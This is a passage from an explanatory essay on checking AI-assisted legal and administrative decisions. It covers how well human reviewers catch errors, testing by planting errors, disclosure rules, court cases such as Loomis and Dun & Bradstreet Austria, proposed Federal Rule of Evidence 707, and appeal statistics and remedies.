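This reply is plausible, but these conditions cost money. Suppose a judge needs an hour to write a ruling and 45 minutes to check an AI draft against the file, so the tool saves her 15 minutes. If the court bought the tool to halve the time per case, it will expect her to finish in 30 minutes, and she will have to skip a third of the checking.

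An agency can also claim to meet the conditions without showing that review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests under the AI Act, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that staff attended a course and have an override button, but only a test that includes incorrect results can show whether they override results when they should.

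The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, commits England's judges to testing AI tools thoroughly. These tests would show more about the risk of wrong decisions if they included the judges who use the tools.

Green and his critics could agree on all four conditions and still disagree about what an agency may do before it has evidence. Green's view is more convincing for detention and asylum, where a mistake can do permanent harm. A court could reasonably start using a tool that sorts incoming mail and measure its errors along the way.

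### What does another reviewer add?

A second reviewer helps much less if both people miss the same errors. Suppose AI writes 1,000 draft rulings, and 50 are wrong. A clerk reviews them and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 10. A judge then reviews the drafts the clerk approved.

errors left = wrong drafts × share the clerk misses × share of those the judge also misses

If the judge catches 80 percent of the wrong drafts the clerk missed, 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 remain. We would expect this if the two reviews were independent and the judge was as good as the clerk. But if she catches only 20 percent of them, 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 remain.

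The lower catch rate is realistic because the errors left after the clerk's review are often hard to catch. If the clerk missed a late postmark because the summary did not mention it, a judge who reads the same summary will probably miss it too. She is more likely to catch it if she works from the original file.

Adding another reviewer can make the result worse. If the clerk checks less carefully because the judge will also review the drafts, his catch rate might fall to 60 percent, leaving 20 wrong drafts. If the judge catches a fifth of those, 16 remain, compared with 10 when the clerk worked carefully and alone. In the Mississippi contract case, having a second lawyer on each side did not keep invented cases out of the filings.

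An agency can also underestimate how many errors are left if its reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, and the clerk and the judge separately check every draft and each find 40. A common method estimates the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of errors that both found. If both found 32 of the same errors, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is correct. If both found 38 of the same errors, the estimate is only about 42. Together they have found 42 different errors, so the agency would conclude that almost none remain, although there are still eight.

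### Practical checks before a decision

Planting errors gives a better measure of what reviewers miss, because the agency knows how many it planted. Airport security does this by showing screeners images of bags with fictional weapons. A court could do the same with drafts from closed cases, so that no planted error could reach a real ruling.

The test needs enough planted errors to give a reasonably precise result. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, her measured detection rate is 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 percent. If she finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who finds every invented case may still overlook missing evidence.

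Other checks apply to individual drafts. The table shows how three of them would probably deal with errors in a draft ruling on the rental deposit.

| Check | Invented case | Real case cited for the wrong point | Late postmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks up every citation | Catches it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| The judge reads the file before the draft | Misses it unless she looks up the case | Misses it unless she reads the case | Likely to catch it |
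| The court shows both parties the draft and discloses the use of AI | A party can catch it by looking up the case | A party's lawyer may catch it | The tenant can catch it, because she has the envelope |

Automatic citation checking is cheap enough to use on every brief and draft order. The software should check quotations as well as case names. Saxena describes a federal appeal, *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, in which a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. Searching for the case names would not have revealed this.

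Reading the file first takes the most time, but it is the best protection against missing facts. The judge can also write down the disputed questions before she opens the draft. In the deposit case, one question would be when the landlord posted the list. She can then check whether the draft answers that question and on what evidence. The citation checks in Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's chambers would not reveal a fact the draft leaves out.

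Disclosing AI use helps only if someone can act on the information. The Santa Clara County Superior Court requires people to disclose AI-generated text, recordings and images in ex parte material, which is filed for requests made without the other side present. The rule is sensible there because the judge can't rely on an opponent to challenge the material. But if nearly every document carries the same notice, judges may stop paying attention to it. They would learn more from a notice that AI summarised the witness statements than from one that AI "assisted" with the document.

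A ban does not depend on a reviewer noticing mistakes, but it also rules out useful help, and people may ignore it, as Judge Neals's intern did. A ban is easier to enforce on a system that a court buys than on a chatbot on someone's phone.

SB 574 bans arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside court, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes if the parties choose it. Two companies that knowingly accept a faster but less certain decision have a good argument against a ban. A ban is easier to justify for bail hearings, because the defendant has not made that choice and human review may never expose a wrong prediction that keeps him in jail.

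## Can the person affected discover the error and appeal?

An appeal corrects an AI error only if five conditions hold. The person affected must learn that AI played a part, receive reasons she can understand, and see the data and sources behind them. She must also have time and either money or a lawyer, and her case must reach a reviewer who examines the facts afresh. If each condition held independently in 70 percent of cases, all five would hold in only about 17 percent.

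### Finding out that AI was involved

A person can sometimes appeal a decision without knowing that AI was used. If a benefits letter overstates her income, she can object to the figure whether a clerk or a program produced it.

Knowing that AI was used matters more when its error looks like human judgement. The asylum applicant whose AI summary left out the police visit to her mother's house is told in her refusal that the police have lost interest in her. She will probably assume that the caseworker read about the visit and didn't believe her, so she will argue that she is truthful. If she knew about the summary, she could ask someone to compare it with the transcript.

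From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them. US federal courts have only guidance that asks judges to consider disclosure. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told the Senate that it does not systematically track the action judges take over AI use in court filings, so a lawyer who suspects an AI error has no official national figures on how often judges find one.

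### Getting reasons: a €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad credit risk. She spent years trying to learn the reason for the rating. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by suggesting that her credit was very good.

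In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK enough information. The ruling became final and the agency told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges asked the EU's highest court what she was entitled to know.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

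An explanation of this kind could have exposed many Robodebt errors. The Australian department could have told the woman who lost her job that she would owe nothing if she had earned less than A$100 in each fortnight on benefits. She had earned nothing in those fortnights, so she would have known at once that the department had the wrong figure for her income.

It is less useful when the data are right and the formula is wrong. If a credit agency tells CK that she would have passed with a different address, she learns that her address counted against her, but not whether people at that address repay less often. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave each of her characteristics, and a list of scores calculated with the same formula over 12 months. This would have made the score much easier to check, but the EU court did not adopt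 these disclosures as a minimum requirement.

Companies often refuse to disclose a formula, claiming it is a trade secret. Under the ruling, they must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

CK had won an important point of law for other people, but the ruling sent her own case back to Vienna, and she still had no explanation more than five years after her first court victory.

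### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when an official makes the decision using a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

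This could help a benefits claimant whose caseworker followed a fraud score. She would still have a right to an explanation, which she might lose under the data protection rules because a caseworker was involved.

However, Article 86 does not entitle her to the file, the formula or the system's error rate. It applies only if the system is classified as high-risk, so she may have no right under it if the AI only summarised her file, because preparatory tools can be exempt. It would probably not help with fixed-rule software like Robodebt's, and people may be unable to use it in practice until the high-risk rules start.

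The organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation. If a caseworker does not know that an AI summary omitted a police visit, she can honestly explain the AI's role and her reasons without revealing the error.

### A secret score and a secret budget

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant could see his risk score but not how the software had calculated it. Wisconsin prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

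Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the company kept its scoring method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It held that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

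Checking the inputs would reveal a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not whether the formula gave too much weight to a real one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017. The Wisconsin court did give later defendants some protection by ruling that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method is secret and that its accuracy has been questioned. This warning may make judges more cautious, but they cannot tell from it whether a particular score is wrong.

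Claimants in Idaho did much better in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care and support for people with low incomes or disabilities, used a formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many of these budgets fell in 2011, the state would not explain how it had calculated them and called the formula a trade secret.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and the court made the state disclose the formula. Experts could then examine how the state had built it. They found that officials had discarded much of the original data because of errors and that the remaining data were too poor to support reliable budgets. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula violated the claimants' right to due process. Under a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to restore budgets while it developed a new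 method.

The difference between the two cases is partly legal, because Idaho's formula set the budgets, whereas the Wisconsin judge could say that COMPAS had only supported a sentence he would have chosen anyway. But access to the formula also mattered. The people in Idaho knew they were getting less help, but they needed the disclosed data to prove that the calculation was unreliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

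A person can also try to keep unreliable AI output out of a trial. US federal courts already require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they used. The rules are less clear when a non-expert presents the output. According to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no federal rule of evidence squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

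Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It would apply when a party offers "machine-generated" evidence without an expert and that evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to meet the standards for expert testimony by showing that the evidence helps decide the case, is based on enough data, and comes from a reliable method reliably applied to the facts. The published version exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

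According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee drafting the rule received 59 written public comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Critics raised several objections:

- "Machine-generated" is too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the rule could make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.
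- The rule might encourage parties to replace experts with machines. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes this argument.
- Technical experts cost money that poorer parties do not have.
- The problem may not exist yet. The Justice Department says that judges can already demand an expert and that it has not seen parties offering AI evidence without one.

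The last objection is open to doubt. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues already see such evidence. She distinguished software that only copies a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool that uses those contents to infer who someone's associates are.

The rule could impose costs on some people and spare others. A tenant who wanted to use an AI analysis of her landlord's accounts might be unable to pay an expert to support it. But if a prosecutor offered such an analysis, the prosecution would have to pay to prove it reliable. Without the rule, the defendant may have to hire an expert to show that it is unreliable.

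In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. Except in unusual cases, the new draft requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side. According to the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone can reproduce the output and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

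The committee chose to study this draft further instead of publishing it for comment. At a meeting on 15 October, expert panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft's definition makes this difficult because it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which could arguably include a program with a few fixed rules.

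Bellin's abstract says the rule did not survive the comment period. That is true of the published text, but the project has not been abandoned. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest start date for any version more than three years away.

Rule 707 would also not apply to many of the decisions in which AI errors do the most harm. The federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings, so Loomis could not have used Rule 707 even in a federal court. Benefits agencies do not have to follow the rules of evidence either. Rule 707 would probably not help the driver in the police report example, because the officer would testify about what he believes he heard, not about the software's output.

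### Time, money and a fresh look

A clear explanation doesn't help a person appeal if it arrives after the deadline. People denied US disability benefits generally have 60 days to appeal. CK needed more than five years just to establish what kind of explanation she could demand. An agency could prevent this by starting the appeal period only once it has provided the reasons and the data.

The cost of proving an error depends on its type. The tenant in the deposit case needs only her envelope to prove it, but the people in Idaho needed lawyers to obtain the formula and experts to analyse it. It would not make sense for one person to pay for all that to recover part of a year's budget. Free legal help therefore matters most for errors that cost many people a small amount each.

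Whoever hears the appeal must also be able to reconsider the facts. In a US disability hearing, an administrative law judge can question the claimant and take new evidence. A Nevada court reviewing an unemployment ruling cannot decide the facts anew, so a claimant may lose there even if the referee approved an AI draft that overlooked a document.

An appeal judge who relies on the same summary can repeat the mistake, just as a second reviewer within the agency can. In the asylum example, she needs the full transcript and ideally a lawyer who points to the page about the police visit. Some people's appeals fail because of their own lawyer's mistake, as in the California dog case, where Torres forfeited his objection to the invented rulings.

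### How many people appeal, and how many win?

Official figures show that people who appeal often succeed, but in some programmes very few people appeal. In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department examined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover. Patients and their doctors had appealed only about 1 percent of denials between 2014 and 2016. The insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials that reached the first stage of appeal.

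By about 2020, claimants in Britain had appealed roughly one in ten decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, according to government figures. Tribunals had changed roughly one in twenty of all decisions. Claimants have usually won between two-thirds and three-quarters of the cases that reached a hearing. In recent years, about half of British asylum appeals have succeeded, and US administrative law judges have approved around half of the disability claims that reached them.

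These figures do not separate AI errors from other mistakes. A successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. The claimant's health may have worsened, or she may have brought a medical report the agency had never seen.

The success rate of appeals does not show how many unappealed decisions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases than people who accept a refusal, which would make the error rate lower among unappealed decisions. But some people may not have appealed because they were too ill or did not understand the letter, and their cases may be just as strong.

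Appeal statistics don't show how many wrong decisions went unappealed. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 500 people appeal, and 300 of them succeed. The other 9,500 decisions could include 95 errors (1 percent) or 1,900 (20 percent), and the appeal statistics would be the same. Michigan's unemployment agency received few protests against MiDAS's fraud findings, yet most of those findings were wrong.

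**Illustration with invented numbers.** An agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions. People appeal 10 percent of them, and 60 percent of those appeals succeed:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60 corrected decisions

The other 940 wrong decisions stand. In 900 of these cases nobody appealed, and in 40 the person appealed and lost.

Better appeal hearings would help only a little here. Even if every appeal succeeded, the agency would correct 100 of the 1,000 errors, while doubling the share of people who appeal, with the same success rate, would correct 120. Robodebt was a more extreme case. The first-level tribunal questioned income averaging in only about one decision for every 1,000 people with debts.

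### Remedies that do not depend on one person's appeal

An agency can delay the effect of a decision until someone has reviewed it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. But if payments continue only for people who appeal, the delay protects only 100 people in the illustration. Requiring an official to check every decision before it takes effect could protect all 1,000, if the official catches the errors. Delaying decisions costs money because the agency will pay some people who turn out not to qualify, and it may never recover those payments.

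Random audits can find errors that nobody has appealed. An independent reviewer takes a sample of cases and decides them again from the original files. If 40 of 400 sampled decisions are wrong, the error rate across all decisions is probably between 7 and 13 percent. That is enough to show a serious problem, but the audit directly corrects only the 40 cases it found.

The next step is to reopen every case that the same fault may have affected. This works well for a wrongly programmed rule, as the Robodebt refunds showed. Errors by language models are harder to trace because each summary may omit something different. If audits showed that a tool often missed facts near the end of long interviews, the Home Office could review all refusals based on summaries of long interviews. It could do so only if it had kept the summaries and recorded which caseworkers used the tool.

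Reopening cases can also unfairly force people to repay money that they received through an agency's mistake and have already spent. The agency can avoid most of this unfairness by reviewing only refusals and demands for repayment.

If the agency refuses to act, people can bring a collective claim. This spreads the cost of lawyers and experts, and a settlement can cover people who never appealed. The Idaho case protected about 4,000 people. But the cases must have a question in common, such as one about a single budget formula. If 4,000 summaries each omit different things, the claimants may need to challenge a shared practice, such as hiding the summaries from applicants.

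Collective claims are also slow. The Idaho case took about five years to settle, which is a long time for someone who needs daily care. A temporary order limited the harm by preventing the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice.
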